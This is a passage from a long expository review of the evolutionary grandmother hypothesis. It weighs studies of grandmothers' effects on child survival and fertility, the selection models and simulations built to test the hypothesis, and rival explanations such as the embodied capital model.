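Grandmothers do well in this count of studies, and better than fathers. But the count doesn't show the average size of the effect, and it gives a study of a few hundred children in a village the same weight as one of many thousands in a province. Small studies can easily miss a real benefit, which would make the count less favourable. Sear and Mace also included borderline results and results that held only for boys or only for girls, which makes it more favourable.

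The gap between 9 of 13 and 9 of 17 is small enough to be chance, though researchers often conclude from such figures that maternal grandmothers are the more reliable helpers. It almost disappears among studies that made some attempt to control for other influences, where 64 percent found a benefit from maternal grandmothers and 60 percent from paternal ones. The case for a difference rests more on studies like the Gambian and Finnish ones, which looked at both grandmothers in one population, and on the children's ages when each grandmother had the most effect. Any benefit from maternal grandmothers was often strongest around weaning, while paternal grandmothers tended to make the most difference, for better or worse, in the first month or year. Deaths that early depend heavily on birth weight, so Sear and Mace suggest that a paternal grandmother affects the baby through how she treats the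 mother during pregnancy, by sharing her work or by harassing her.

Several factors could explain a difference between maternal and paternal grandmothers. Men usually have children later than women, so a child's paternal grandmother tends to be older than the maternal one. She can also be less certain that the child is her descendant. And in many farming societies a wife moves in with her husband's family, where her children may have to compete with his mother for food and attention.

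Competition at home could also explain some of the exceptions. The one study that found worse survival with a maternal grandmother was of the Chewa of Malawi, who trace descent through women. Page and colleagues report that researchers have attributed higher child mortality with maternal grandmothers in such matrilineal societies to competition for resources. If this is right, a grandmother's side of the family may matter less than whether she depends on the same resources as the child. However, the Chewa data left out the effect of grandmothers on children whose mothers had died, and local accounts suggested that these children needed their grandmothers most.

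Maternal grandmothers do not always help in patrilineal societies. *Grandmothers and Children's Schooling in Sub-Saharan Africa* describes two African cases in which researchers found no benefit. Among the Kipsigis of Kenya, Monique Borgerhoff Mulder attributed this to strong ties on the father's side. Among the Dogon, Beverly Strassmann found that girls tended to grow faster without a maternal grandmother, probably because a grandmother made them work hard at jobs such as weeding her garden.

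Few of these studies cover foragers. Hill and Hurtado found no effect of grandparents on child deaths among the Ache, which is unsurprising given how little food old Ache women provide. Nobody has shown in a large forager sample that a grandmother's presence lowers child mortality, so applying the results from farming populations to our ancestors means assuming that families under similar pressure would have benefited similarly.

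### Families in which everyone lives longer

Long-lived grandmothers may have healthier grandchildren even if they do nothing to help them, because grandmothers and grandchildren share genes, and often land, drinking water and infections. A study that compares families has to rule out these explanations.

Sear and Mace reply that healthy families can't be the whole explanation, because then every kind of living relative would be associated with better survival at every age, whereas grandfathers hardly matter and grandmothers' benefits are concentrated at particular ages. This argument is good but incomplete. A healthy woman tends to have a healthy daughter, who may then carry heavier babies and produce more milk. Only the mother's side can affect a child this way, so it could make maternal grandmothers look helpful and paternal grandmothers useless. But this effect should be strongest in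 infancy, when a child depends most on the mother's body, and the Gambian and Finnish studies found no benefit then.

If inherited health explained why children with living grandmothers survive more often, a living maternal grandfather should show the same link, but he did in only two of 12 studies. Strassmann and Garrard (2011), however, combined studies of patrilineal populations and found fewer deaths among children whose mother's mother or father was alive. They found no such benefit from the father's parents. This supports a difference between the two sides of the family but weakens the argument that grandmothers' help must be the reason for it. Few researchers think grandfathers do much for small children, so a similar benefit from both of the mother's parents may partly reflect her family's health or circumstances.

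Wealth is another possible cause, because richer women may live longer and lose fewer grandchildren. The Gambian records do not cover wealth. Chapman and colleagues found that separating families with land from those without did not improve their predictions, though two classes are a crude measure. Wealth is still unlikely to explain a benefit confined to maternal grandmothers. In both places most couples settled with or near the husband's family, and Finnish farms usually passed to the eldest son, so family wealth should have produced at least as large a benefit from paternal grandmothers.

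Disease can make a relative's death seem to endanger a child if it kills several members of a family at once. Sear and Mace mention a study in which losing a father raised a child's risk of death for only one month, which suggests that an infection had killed both. Death rates also differ between places. In the Gambian data, 105 of every 1,000 babies died in their first year in the village of Manduar and 295 in Jali, only a few kilometres away. Malaria may explain the difference. Sear and colleagues adjusted for the village, but no model can adjust for every local condition that affects health, such as a well or swamp.

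The family term u in the model accounts for the similarity of siblings' risks, but the model assumes that u is unrelated to whether the grandmother is alive. If healthy families have both more living grandmothers and fewer child deaths, the estimate is still biased. Comparing siblings would remove much of this bias. Suppose a girl who turned two while her grandmother was alive survived, but her brother, who turned two after the grandmother's death, did not. They had the same parents and grew up in the same house, so stable differences between families can't explain the different outcomes. But the brother had an older mother and more siblings, and if a failed harvest killed his grandmother, it may have weakened him too.

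Another way to separate help from inheritance is to compare grandchildren who live at different distances. A woman is equally related to all of them, but she can cook only for those nearby. Engelhardt and colleagues made this comparison for families in historical Quebec, and their results indicate that how near a grandmother lived affected what she could contribute. In Medical Xpress (2019), their co-author Patrick Bergeron said the findings showed that a grandmother's influence can depend on context. Shared genes can't easily explain a benefit that depends on distance. But families do not scatter at random, and a daughter who moved far away may have gone to rougher land with fewer neighbours. And if grandmothers move in when a child is already sick, nearby grandmothers will seem less useful than they are.

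Better evidence would come from changes in what grandmothers can do that are unrelated to their families' health. Sheppard and Sear give two examples in *Do grandparents compete with or support their grandchildren?* (2016). After apartheid, South Africa's old-age pension gave some grandparents extra money, and grandchildren's nutrition improved when the grandmother in the household had access to it, but not when the grandfather did. In Senegal, researchers taught grandmothers about health during and after pregnancy, and their daughters and daughters-in-law were more likely to follow the advice than women in a comparison group. Neither study measured deaths, but both show that grandmothers can improve conditions that a child's survival depends on.

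Maternal grandmothers probably saved some children between the ages of one and five in farming populations with high child mortality. None of the alternative explanations accounts well for a benefit that appears only after infancy and only with maternal grandmothers. The benefit was probably modest, and it was absent in some populations. The presence of paternal grandmothers helped in some places and did harm in others.

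### Effects on the number of births

A grandmother can also have more descendants if her children have more babies, so in 2004 Mirkka Lahdenperä, Virpi Lummaa and their colleagues counted all of a woman's grandchildren. According to Discover's *Granny Guards the Genes*, they used records of about 2,800 Finnish and Canadian women who lived between 1700 and 1900, and found that women had, on average, two more grandchildren for every ten years they lived past 50. The children of long-lived women started families earlier, had babies more often and raised more of them.

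Two extra grandchildren a decade is a large effect, but family health could explain this estimate more easily than the others. A woman who reaches 80 may have healthy children who would have had large families without her. Chapman and Lummaa's later research in Finland found less evidence of an effect. Women did not have their first baby any earlier if their mother or mother-in-law was alive. Births came closer together when both were alive, but not significantly so when only one was.

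Census data point in the opposite direction. In *Living with own or husband's mother in the household*, Huber, Zahourek and Fieder (2017) analysed data on almost 2.5 million married women aged 15 to 34 in 14 countries. About 87 percent lived with neither their own mother nor their husband's, and in every country these women had more children than those who lived with their own mother. After adjustment for age, time since marriage, education, work and whether they lived in a town, the difference was 13 percent overall, ranging from 3 percent in the United States to 48 percent in Sudan. Women who lived with their mother-in-law had about as few children as those who lived with their own mother.

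The study by Huber and colleagues is weaker evidence against a benefit from grandmothers than it seems. It compared women by who shared their home, so a woman whose mother lived next door and minded the children every day counted as having no mother present. Couples may also move out when they have more children and need more space, in which case family size determines who lives together. None of the women had reached the end of her fertile years, and those living with a mother or mother-in-law had started having children earlier but had them more slowly. The analysis counted children ever born and ignored deaths. The study still counts against any simple assumption that having an older woman in the home leads to more births.

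More babies do not necessarily mean more surviving children. Huber and colleagues cite Sear and Coall's review of 39 studies, in which a woman's own mother was associated with higher fertility in just over 30 percent of studies and her husband's mother in about 70 percent. Mothers-in-law may therefore be better at increasing births than at keeping children alive. In the Gambia, the odds of dying in infancy were 1.8 times as high for babies born less than two years after the previous child as for those born after a gap of four years or more. If a grandmother speeds up her daughter-in-law's births without also helping to feed the children, additional deaths could offset some of the extra births.

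### Grandmothers near the end of life

The return explanation depends on the burden old parents impose as well as on what they contribute. Chapman and colleagues looked for such a burden by comparing grandmothers by age and by how long they had left to live. The registers contain no medical histories, so the researchers used closeness to death as a rough sign of poor health.

| Grandmother, compared with one who had died | Age of grandchild | Odds of surviving each year | 95% interval |
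|---|---|---|---|
| Mother's mother, 50–75 | 2–5 | 1.30 | 1.07–1.57 |
| Mother's mother, 3 or more years from death | 2–5 | 1.25 | 1.03–1.51 |
| Mother's mother, over 75 | 0–2 | 0.69 | 0.42–1.12 |
| Father's mother, over 75 | 0–2 | 0.63 | 0.42–0.95 |
| Father's mother, within a year of death | 0–2 | 0.63 | 0.42–0.95 |

Toddlers were more likely to survive with a maternal grandmother only if she had at least three years left to live, so by this measure she stopped being useful before she died. Babies were less likely to survive if their father's mother was over 75 or about to die. With the same assumed death rates as before, a paternal grandmother over 75 would raise the number of deaths before the second birthday from 19 to about 28 per 100 newborns. This estimate is very imprecise, with an interval of one to 19 extra deaths.

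Chapman and colleagues suggest that a frail paternal grandmother took food and attention from a baby in the same house, or strained the mother during pregnancy. They think maternal grandmothers did no such harm because they usually lived elsewhere. However, the estimate for maternal grandmothers over 75 is nearly as bad as the one for paternal grandmothers. It isn't statistically significant, but it comes from only 121 children, compared with 187 for paternal grandmothers. These samples are too small to show that paternal grandmothers were harmful and maternal grandmothers were not.

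We also don't know whether the harmful grandmothers lived with the babies. Chapman and colleagues had no housing records for the families, so they inferred from custom that old women lived with the son who inherited the farm, typically the eldest. When a woman was 75, her eldest son would usually have been about fifty, so any newborn by one of her sons was probably a younger son's, and he may have had his own house.

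Bad years could also explain the result for grandmothers close to death. Famine or a hard winter would kill weak old women and babies in the same months, even if neither had taken anything from the other. Only seven grandchildren died of the same cause as their grandmother in the year of her death or the years just before it, so direct infection doesn't explain the result. Hunger still could, because it can kill an old woman through a stroke and a baby through diarrhoea. The analysis adjusted for the decade of a child's birth, but a decade is too long to isolate the effect of one failed harvest. Chapman and colleagues also made about two dozen comparisons between various kinds of living grandmothers and dead ones, and chance alone would make about one of these look significant. Both results showing harm were only just statistically significant.

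Even if the harm was real, few children were exposed to it. Babies spent 307 child-years with a paternal grandmother over 75 in the same parish, while toddlers spent 6,576 child-years with a maternal grandmother aged 50 to 75. At the assumed death rates, there would have been about 15 more deaths among the babies and nearly 60 fewer among the toddlers, so lifelong devotion to old women could still have been beneficial overall.

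## How help to grandchildren could select for longer life

In farming villages with high child mortality, grandmothers probably saved a few toddlers in every hundred. Whether help on this scale could have lengthened human life depends on how strongly selection acts on survival at fifty or sixty, and on the biological trade-offs of a longer-lasting body. Researchers have studied this by adding help between relatives to Hamilton's mathematics and by simulating whole populations over thousands of generations.

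### Why the force of selection falls to zero

Hamilton calculated how much faster a lineage would multiply if its members survived slightly better at one particular age. In a population that is neither growing nor shrinking, the force of selection on survival at age a is:

S(a) = [l(a+1)m(a+1) + l(a+2)m(a+2) + …] / T

Here l(x) is the chance that a newborn girl lives to age x, m(x) is the average number of daughters a woman has at that age, and T is the average age of mothers when their daughters are born. The sum in brackets is therefore the number of daughters a newborn girl can expect to have after age a. In a growing population we also multiply each term by e^(−rx), where r is the yearly growth rate, because a daughter born later joins a larger population and makes up a smaller share of it.

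The sum is largest before women begin to have children, because all their births lie ahead. It shrinks with each year of childbearing. After the last birth, it is zero however many women are still alive, because m(x) is zero at every later age.

In 2003 the demographer Ronald Lee extended this calculation to include help. In his theory, selection on survival at a given age depends on a weighted average of the births an individual has still to come and the food and care they have still to give. If parents already have the best balance between having more children and investing more in each one, an extra birth brings no advantage, and selection depends only on the help still to come.

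### What old foragers' food is worth

Davison and Gurven (2022), in *The importance of elders*, estimated this help from records of how much food people produce at each age. They assumed that a group pools its food and gives everyone the same fraction of what they need. If E is the food produced divided by the food needed, they multiply birth rates and divide death rates by:

Z = E(γ + 1) / (E + γ)

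The number γ sets how severely hunger affects people. With γ at 0.3, a group that is 10 percent short of food has about 2.5 percent fewer births, and one that is 50 percent short has 19 percent fewer. Davison and Gurven began with a slightly hungry population growing at 1 percent a year and calculated how much faster it would grow if women of a certain age produced more food. They multiplied the increase by those women's average relatedness to the group and by k, the probability that people share as they are supposed to.

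The table shows the shares of lifetime births and lifetime food production that remain at different ages. Horticulturalists are people who live mainly from small gardens.

| Share of lifetime total still to come | Hunter-gatherers | Horticulturalists | Wild chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births, at age 30 | 37% | 30% | 20% |
| Births, at age 40 | 8% | 5% | 4% |
| Food production, at age 30 | 66% | 64% | 21% |
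| Food production, at age 40 | 45% | 40% | 7% |
| Food production, at age 50 | 24% | 21% | 2% |

At forty, a hunter-gatherer woman has had nearly all her children but has almost half of her food production ahead of her. Because the main analysis uses the same relatedness and k at every age, each age's share of the benefit to relatives equals its share of the food produced. Women past fifty are 11 percent of the population and provide nearly a quarter of the food.

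Davison and Gurven expressed the benefit as an equivalent number of children. If everyone shared perfectly and were as closely related as parent and child, the food a woman produces between the ages of 50 and 80 would be worth three to five extra children. If relatedness were 0.2 and people shared half the time, it would be worth 0.7 to 0.8 of a child. The smaller figure is more believable, because Davison and Gurven put average relatedness within food-sharing groups at about 0.15 for the BaYaka and 0.18 for the Agta.

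Even the smaller figure overestimates the selective benefit of an old woman's survival, because it counts all the food she produces, including what she eats herself. It measures what the group would lose if women of her age could no longer forage but still had to eat. If she died, the group would lose her food but would also have one fewer person to feed. A woman of 68 who digs up just enough for herself counts as a contributor in these estimates, although her family would have no less food without her. Production also falls steeply in the sixties among hunter-gatherers and in the seventies among horticulturalists, so the value of an old woman's survival, counting food alone, reaches zero while she is still working.

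Other kinds of help could extend the benefit. Davison and Gurven modelled teaching, assuming that ten years of instruction from the age of ten doubles the speed at which a pupil learns to forage. Under that assumption, if teaching takes little effort and everyone shares with close kin, the group's growth rises from 1 percent a year to between 1.06 and 1.12 percent. An old man who can no longer hunt might therefore still be useful by teaching.

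Horticulturalists produce larger surpluses than hunter-gatherers, but their food has slightly less effect because their death rates are already lower. Chimpanzees feed themselves by about age five and produce little surplus, so even a chimpanzee with a human lifespan would have little to give. Davison and Gurven also imagined chimpanzees that lived and died at their usual ages but foraged and shared like humans. Food from older adults then became valuable enough to favour longer life. They infer that difficult foraging came before long lives in human evolution. This is plausible, but chimpanzees obtain only 217 kilocalories an hour, compared with 729 for hunter-gatherers, and they don't pool food. The calculation can't show how an ancestor like them would have started to forage and share like humans.

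### Helping grandchildren or having another child

When old women provide food that keeps their relatives alive, selection can favor longer life in women, but the benefit may be too small to favor an end to childbearing. Suppose, using invented figures, that a woman has six young grandchildren, each with a 0.60 chance of growing up, and her help raises this to 0.66. On average she gains 6 × 0.06 = 0.36 surviving grandchildren. Her relatedness to each is one quarter, so her inclusive fitness rises by 0.09. Another child of her own, with the same 0.60 chance and relatedness of one half, would add 0.30.

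| What the woman does | Extra survivors | Relatedness | Gain in inclusive fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps her six grandchildren | 0.36 | 1/4 | 0.09 |
| Has one more child and gives no help | 0.60 | 1/2 | 0.30 |
| Helps, and her daughters have one extra child | 1.02 | 1/4 | 0.255 |
| Helps, and her daughters have two extra children | 1.68 | 1/4 | 0.42 |

Selection would favor a grandmother living longer to give this help, but not giving up a baby to do so. To pass on as many genes through her grandchildren's better survival alone, she would have to raise each one's chance of surviving from 0.60 to 0.80, or help 20 grandchildren instead of six.

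The last two rows include extra grandchildren, who also have a 0.66 chance of growing up. Two extra births make up for the baby the grandmother didn't have, but one doesn't. This is why advocates of the hypothesis put so much weight on daughters having babies sooner. The comparison would also shift if late pregnancies were dangerous, or if a woman with a baby could still give her grandchildren some help.

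The gain of 0.09 also has to make up for any births lost in youth because of a longer-lasting body. Every young mother bears that loss, but only women who reach 45 get the benefit. Among foragers, an average of 64 percent of those who reach 15 live to 45, so the benefit averaged over all young women is 0.058, enough to offset the loss of nearly a fifth of a child early in life. Among wild chimpanzees, only about 8 percent of those who reach 15 live to 45. At that survival rate, the average benefit of the same help is 0.007, which offsets the loss of only a fortieth of a child. If our ancestors died as young as chimpanzees do, selection for longer life through grandmothers' help must have been very weak at first.

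### A simulation in which grandmothers made no difference

In *Grandmothering and natural selection* (2011), Kachel, Premo and Hublin used an agent-based simulation, which follows each member of an imaginary population, to see whether helping grandchildren could select for longer life.

1. The population has about 1,000 people, with death rates based mostly on those of recent hunter-gatherers. Each person inherits two copies of a gene that controls how steeply the risk of death rises in old age.
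2. People can have children from the age of 15. When a woman reproduces, the program picks the father at random from all adult men, however old.
3. Each gene copy that a child inherits has a 5 percent chance of mutating, which typically shifts longevity by about half a year up or down.
4. In some runs, grandmothers shorten the time between their daughters' births and improve the survival of their daughters' children.
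5. The program stops after 10,000 simulated years, or about 500 generations.

Longevity rose by about five years whether or not grandmothers helped. Kachel and colleagues concluded that selection on women near or past the end of fertility is too weak for grandmothering to explain human lifespans. They did find that any help that let mothers conceive again sooner favoured a shorter reproductive period.

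Hawkes, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *A reappraisal of grandmothering and natural selection*, objected that longer life had no drawbacks in this simulation. People who lived longer were more likely to survive the childbearing years, so longevity rose in every run and grandmothers' help made little difference. A man of eighty was also as likely to become a father as a man of twenty, so long-lived men had more children, which further favoured long life with or without grandmothers.

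Hawkes and colleagues also criticised the simulation's measure of longevity, which was the age at which the yearly death rate rises above 1. A value of 49 on this scale means that a 15-year-old can expect to live 20 more years, and a value of 342 means 80 more.

Their argument about time is weaker because it treats a variance as a limit in years. They calculated that mutation could raise longevity by at most about 6.25 years in 10,000 years, so a rise of five years would show strong selection. But 6.25 is the product of the mutation rate, the variance of the mutations and the number of generations (0.05 × 0.5² × 500), which is a variance in years squared.

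More persuasively, they ran the simulation again for 200,000 years. Longevity changed little in the first 10,000 years but rose a great deal after that, and when men's fertility declined with age as women's did, longevity rose faster with grandmothers than without. However, these runs gave grandmothers an unrealistically large effect. No child with a living grandmother died before the age of ten, and grandmothers' help let mothers wean babies at one. Longevity also kept rising in runs with no grandmothers and no old fathers. The original result therefore doesn't refute the hypothesis, but the new runs don't establish that realistic help would lengthen life. Kachel and colleagues published a reply, *Grandmothering and natural selection revisited*, and Hawkes's group later built its own model.

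### Simulations in which grandmothers lengthened life

In *Increased longevity evolves from grandmothering*, Kim, Coxworth and Hawkes (2012) simulated a population that started with lifespans like those of chimpanzees and in which longer life also had a disadvantage. Lifespans doubled in less than 60,000 simulated years. According to the magazine Scienceline, grandmothers rose from 1 percent to 43 percent of the females looking after children.

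This model's equations always produce the same result from the same starting point, but chance matters when few women live long enough to help. Kim, McQueen and colleagues (2014) therefore rebuilt the model as an agent-based simulation in *Grandmothering drives the evolution of longevity in a probabilistic model*. Each person in the simulation has an expected adult lifespan, L.

1. The program begins with 500 women and 500 men whose L averages 20 years. A person's chance of dying each year is 1/L at every age.
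2. Mothers wean children at two, and children depend on an adult until age L/6. Girls mature at L/2.5 + 2. Longer-lived women therefore start having babies later, and their children take longer to become independent.
3. A woman can conceive only when she has no dependent child, and it takes her a year on average to conceive and give birth. Fertility ends at 45 for everyone.
4. Men compete to be the father from the age of 15. A man with a higher L has less chance of winning.
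5. A child's L is an average of its parents' values. In 5 percent of cases it mutates, typically by about 5 percent.
6. A woman past 45 who has no dependent child adopts the oldest weaned child still with its mother, and the mother can then conceive again. The older woman can do this until she becomes frail, at 75 or at twice her L, whichever comes first.
7. When the population exceeds 1,000, the program removes independent people at random, along with any child who depends on them.

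Only women with an L above 22.5 can help as grandmothers, because women with a lower L become frail before their fertility ends. A woman with an L of 20, for example, becomes frail at 40.

Kim and colleagues first ran the program 30 times for a million years without grandmothering. In 22 runs, L stayed low and ended at 22.0 on average. In the other eight, L rose above 30 and the population died out, because longer-lived men still had an advantage in fathering children even as women's births became too infrequent to replace the dead.

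They then took a population with an average L of 20.6, allowed grandmothering, and ran the program 30 more times, for two million years each. In 21 runs L rose and settled at about 41. In one it was still rising, and in eight it stayed below 23. The rise from 23 to 38 took 250,000 to 300,000 years, and no population that passed 25 fell back. This agrees with the invented example above, in which help was worth very little while hardly anyone lived long enough to give it.

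The result depends on how long children need feeding. When Kim and colleagues made children independent 10 percent earlier, grandmothering didn't lengthen life in any run over the next million years. When they made independence 10 percent later, populations without grandmothers quickly died out. This fits Hawkes's idea that the process began when children could no longer feed themselves, but the process works only if mothers without help could barely raise enough children to replace themselves.

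The result also depends on an unmeasured trade-off between how long men live and their chance of fathering children. At an L of 20, an extra year of expected life reduces a man's chance of fathering a child by about 9.5 percent, but at an L of 40 the reduction is only 1.3 percent. Kim and colleagues based this trade-off on Williams's argument that selection for longer life should reduce vigour in youth. With a different trade-off, lifespans would settle at a different level.

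Another difficulty is that grandmothers in this simulation adopt any child, related or not. Kim and colleagues consider this a cautious assumption, because help that goes to strangers gives a long-lived family less advantage. But it also means that a woman's help does almost nothing to spread her own genes. Longer life spreads mainly because other women's help removes much of its disadvantage. At an L of 42, a child depends on an adult until seven, but if an older woman adopts him at about four and a half, his mother can have her next baby more than two years sooner. She would benefit just as much if she later refused to adopt anyone herself, but the simulation doesn't include that option. So it shows how help could offset the disadvantage of a long life, but not that selection would keep old women helping.

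Other simulations suggest that selection for longer life depends on who receives help. Hawkes and colleagues describe a 2008 model by Lee in which sharing among a grandmother, her daughters and their children maintained human-like lifespans. Davison and Gurven report that when people in such simulations shared with anyone and got nothing back, fewer children died, but selection did not favour living past the reproductive years.

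### Letting the end of fertility evolve

Kim and colleagues fixed the last birth at 45, so their model didn't explain why women don't remain fertile for longer. *Evolution of longevity, age at last birth and sexual conflict with grandmothering* (Chan, Hawkes and Kim, 2016) presents a model in which the age at last birth can evolve to anywhere from 20 to 75. This model also uses more realistic death rates and lets grandmothers help only their own daughters.

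Without help, a long-lived woman in this model has 0.11 births a year, or one every nine years, because she waits until each child is eight before conceiving again. If her mother is alive and past childbearing, she has 0.33 births a year, or one every three years. Each daughter of childbearing age gives an older woman 0.22 extra grandchildren a year, which adds 0.22 × ¼ = 0.055 to her inclusive fitness. If the older woman kept having babies without help, she would have 0.11 a year, which would also add 0.11 × ½ = 0.055. Helping and breeding are therefore equally good for a woman with one such daughter, but helping is twice as good for a woman with two, because the model gives each daughter the full benefit however many sisters she has.

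Populations in this model settled at lifespans like those of either great apes or hunter-gatherers. Grandmothering moved them from the shorter lifespan to the longer one without raising women's age at last birth. Kim, McQueen and Hawkes reached a similar result in 2019 with an agent-based model in which women's fertility still ended before 50.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the disadvantages of longer life so that this change could happen. They also set birth rates so that a population with human lifespans couldn't survive without grandmothers. Given those choices, their results show that the grandmother hypothesis is mathematically consistent, but they are weak evidence that events took this course. At the end of the process, how long people lived depended mostly on competition among men and hardly at all on grandmothering.

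The model also assumes that a grandmother triples her daughter's birth rate, which is far more than researchers have observed, including in the Finnish records. Such records may understate the effect, because women without mothers can get help from others. But a model that needs a threefold effect is of little use for estimating what a grandmother adds when fathers, sisters and aunts also help.

| | Kachel and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Chan and colleagues |
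|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of longer life | None | Later maturity, children dependent for longer, fewer paternities for men | Later maturity, fewer births, fewer paternities for men |
| Who gets the help | Daughters and their children | Any mother with a weaned child | Daughters |
| End of fertility | Can evolve | Fixed at 45 | Can evolve |
| Effect of grandmothering on lifespan | None in 10,000 years | About doubled in 21 of 30 runs over two million years | Starts the change to long life but hardly affects its final length |

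Most of the disagreement comes from how large an evolutionary disadvantage longer life carries. If there is no disadvantage, longer life evolves without help from grandmothers. If the disadvantage is large enough to keep a population at ape-like lifespans, help that reduces it can allow lifespans to rise. Nobody has measured this disadvantage in ancestral humans, and running the simulations for longer can't determine its size.

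Researchers outside this exchange have obtained results similar to those of Hawkes's group in two models. *Grandmothering and cognitive resources are required for the emergence of menopause* (Aimé, André and Raymond, 2017) used artificial neural networks to let simulated women's decisions about reproduction evolve freely. Menopause and a long life after it evolved under some conditions, but only when the model included both grandmothering and cognitive resources, meaning abilities such as skill and knowledge that can remain useful in later life; avoiding the dangers of late childbirth was not enough. *On age-specific selection and extensive lifespan beyond menopause* (Pang, 2020) found that a long post-reproductive life could evolve when females went on contributing to their own descendants late in life, because selection then weakened more slowly with age against mutations that harm survival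 than against those that harm fertility.

### Why grandmothering is rare

If natural selection favors helping grandchildren, we might expect many more species to have long-lived grandmothers. Field and Bonsall (2017) answer this objection in *Evolutionary stability and the rarity of grandmothering* by comparing a female who stops breeding to help with one who keeps breeding.

Let β be the time needed to conceive and carry a baby, τ₁ the age of weaning and τ₂ the age at which a child becomes independent. A mother without help has a baby every β + τ₂ years. If a grandmother takes over each child at weaning, the mother has one every β + τ₁ years. Let α be the number of grandchildren, each from a different grown child, that the grandmother can look after at once. Helping beats breeding only if:

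α > 2(β + τ₁) / (τ₂ − τ₁)

The 2 appears because a woman is twice as closely related to her own children as to her grandchildren. She must also live long enough after her fertility ends to raise a weaned child to independence, which takes τ₂ − τ₁ years. For ancestral humans, Field and Bonsall assume that β is one year and that mothers wean their children at age two. These values give the following requirements.

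| Age at independence | Grandchildren she must look after at once | Years she must live after fertility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | More than 6 | More than 1 |
| 4 | More than 3 | More than 2 |
| 5 | More than 2 | More than 3 |
| 8 | More than 1 | More than 6 |

If children become independent early, a grandmother has to help an unrealistic number of families at once. If they become independent late, helping one or two families is enough, but she has to live longer. Field and Bonsall conclude that only species between these extremes can meet both requirements, so we should expect grandmothering to be rare.

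The need to help enough grandchildren probably excludes far more species than the need for a long life does. Most young mammals feed themselves soon after weaning, so τ₂ − τ₁ is close to zero and no grandmother could help enough of them. Women in foraging societies easily live long enough.

Both would have been a problem for an ancestor with an ape-like lifespan. The few wild chimpanzees who reach 45 live five more years on average. With that lifespan, an average grandmother could care for a child until independence only if it became independent before seven, and she would need to look after at least two at once. Grandmothers in some human populations may also have too little time. Page and colleagues estimate that Agta women can help for seven years, which is two years too short to look after a child from weaning at two until 11.

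Field and Bonsall's formula leaves out any improvement in grandchildren's survival, which would make helping more worthwhile. It also ignores the chance that a grandmother lives too far away to help. But researchers can measure every quantity in it, so they can check whether other species meet its requirements. If old females help their grandchildren in a species that doesn't meet them, that help can't explain why the females stopped breeding.

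Davison and Gurven answer the objection differently, arguing that few species have both surplus food and reliable sharing. Giving food away leaves an animal short unless it can produce more than it needs, and the giver gains only if the food goes to relatives or to others who will share in return. Chance could also delay the process, even in a suitable species. In the simulation by Kim and colleagues, eight of the 30 populations had not begun to change after two million years.

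Grandmothers can evidently help raise their grandchildren and still go on breeding. Davison and Gurven cite research in which Asian elephants living with their mothers had calves closer together, and the calves survived better. Yet elephant fertility and health decline together, and females don't live long after their last birth. Killer whale grandmothers also improve the survival of their grandchildren, but they stop breeding. Davison and Gurven suggest that explaining menopause may require some disadvantage to continued breeding, such as dangerous late pregnancies or conflict between the generations.

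## Other explanations of long life after fertility

Even if grandmothers helped their grandchildren, that help may not be the reason humans live so long. People could also have come to live past fifty because grandfathers hunted, because a woman's youngest children still needed her, or because selection favored men who fathered babies late in life. These alternatives matter for the return explanation of filial care because only some of them make old parents useful to their grown children.

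### Skilled foragers and the embodied capital model

According to the embodied capital model, long life evolved because foraging skill takes decades to learn and the surplus food that men and women produce later in life feeds the young. Kaplan, Gurven and colleagues (2010), in *Learning, menopause, and the human adaptive complex*, use this model to explain menopause. Their data come mostly from the Tsimane, who forage and grow crops in lowland Bolivia.

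People keep getting better at finding food after their bodies have passed their peak. Ache hunters, for example, are strongest at about 25 but bring home the most meat between 40 and 50. A woman of 45 is therefore a productive worker. Pregnancy puts more strain on her than it would on a daughter of 20, and if it kills or weakens her, the family loses a skilled forager. Her eggs are also of lower quality, and any child she has will need feeding for almost two decades. Her daughter already has small children and too little food for them. The older woman may then leave more descendants by feeding existing children than by having another.

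This account also explains why mothers help their daughters have children rather than the reverse. A young woman is as closely related to a full brother or sister as to her own child, so she could in principle pass on as many genes by helping her mother. Kaplan and colleagues argue that the daughter can bear children more easily, while her mother produces more food.

Men can father children into old age, but in these societies few do. In a sample of 182 Tsimane husbands, about 90 percent had no more children after their wives' last birth, and half of the rest had a second, younger wife. The proportion was also 90 percent among Ache men who had had more than one child with the same woman. Kaplan and colleagues argue that a woman of 20 will usually prefer a man of 25 to one of 50, because the older man will die sooner and already has children to feed. The older man therefore does better by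 feeding the descendants he has.

The researchers recorded who had obtained the food on 3,850 occasions when Tsimane people ate. Net transfers, meaning food given minus food received, went from older to younger generations. Parents kept giving food to their grown children. Gifts to grandchildren peaked when the givers were in their sixties, and net transfers came close to zero after 70. Grandfathers gave more calories than grandmothers, but women did more of the childcare, food processing and housework, and both sexes worked for about the same total time. According to *Reproduction and production in a social context*, men in ten hunter-gatherer societies produced 68 percent of all calories and 97 percent of the surplus left after producers had fed themselves.

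If ancestral families lived like this, old fathers were at least as useful as old mothers. But the Tsimane grow rice, so an old man's output there doesn't reliably show what he could have produced by foraging alone. Hunting skill may also peak earlier than the model assumes. Hagen (2026), in *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children*, cites an analysis of about 23,000 hunting records from 40 places, in which skill peaked in the early thirties and then changed little for many years. A hunter of fifty would still have had a surplus, but not because he had spent decades improving. Kaplan and colleagues say that their evidence doesn't test the theory, because they developed the theory to fit that evidence.

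### Feeding a family when births continue

Kaplan and colleagues also calculated what would happen if Tsimane women delayed menopause by about ten years. Parents' surplus in later life would then go to their own dependent children, leaving nothing for grandchildren, and the whole lineage would consume more food than it produced.

Hagen repeated this exercise for hunter-gatherers, using a much wider range of assumptions. Each simulated couple has a first child when the woman is 20 and another every three or four years until she is 30, 38, 50 or 60. Children leave home at 20, and death rates are similar to those of the Hadza and !Kung. A person's daily food production is:

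production = P × strength^α × skill^(1 − α)

P is the most food an adult of that sex can produce. Strength and skill are fractions of their maximum, and α sets how much strength matters compared with skill. For example, if the two mattered equally, a girl with 60 percent of full strength and 40 percent of full skill would produce 49 percent of P, since √(0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.49. Hagen ran the program for 7,776 combinations of values. The table gives average results over the woman's life from age 20 to 80. A family's balance is the food it produces minus the food it eats.

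| Age at last birth | Births, three years apart | Balance (kcal a day) | Births, four years apart | Balance (kcal a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.8 | 225 | 2.8 | 327 |
| 38 | 6.1 | −40 | 4.5 | 148 |
| 50 | 8.8 | −332 | 6.5 | −78 |
| 60 | 10.3 | −503 | 8.0 | −248 |

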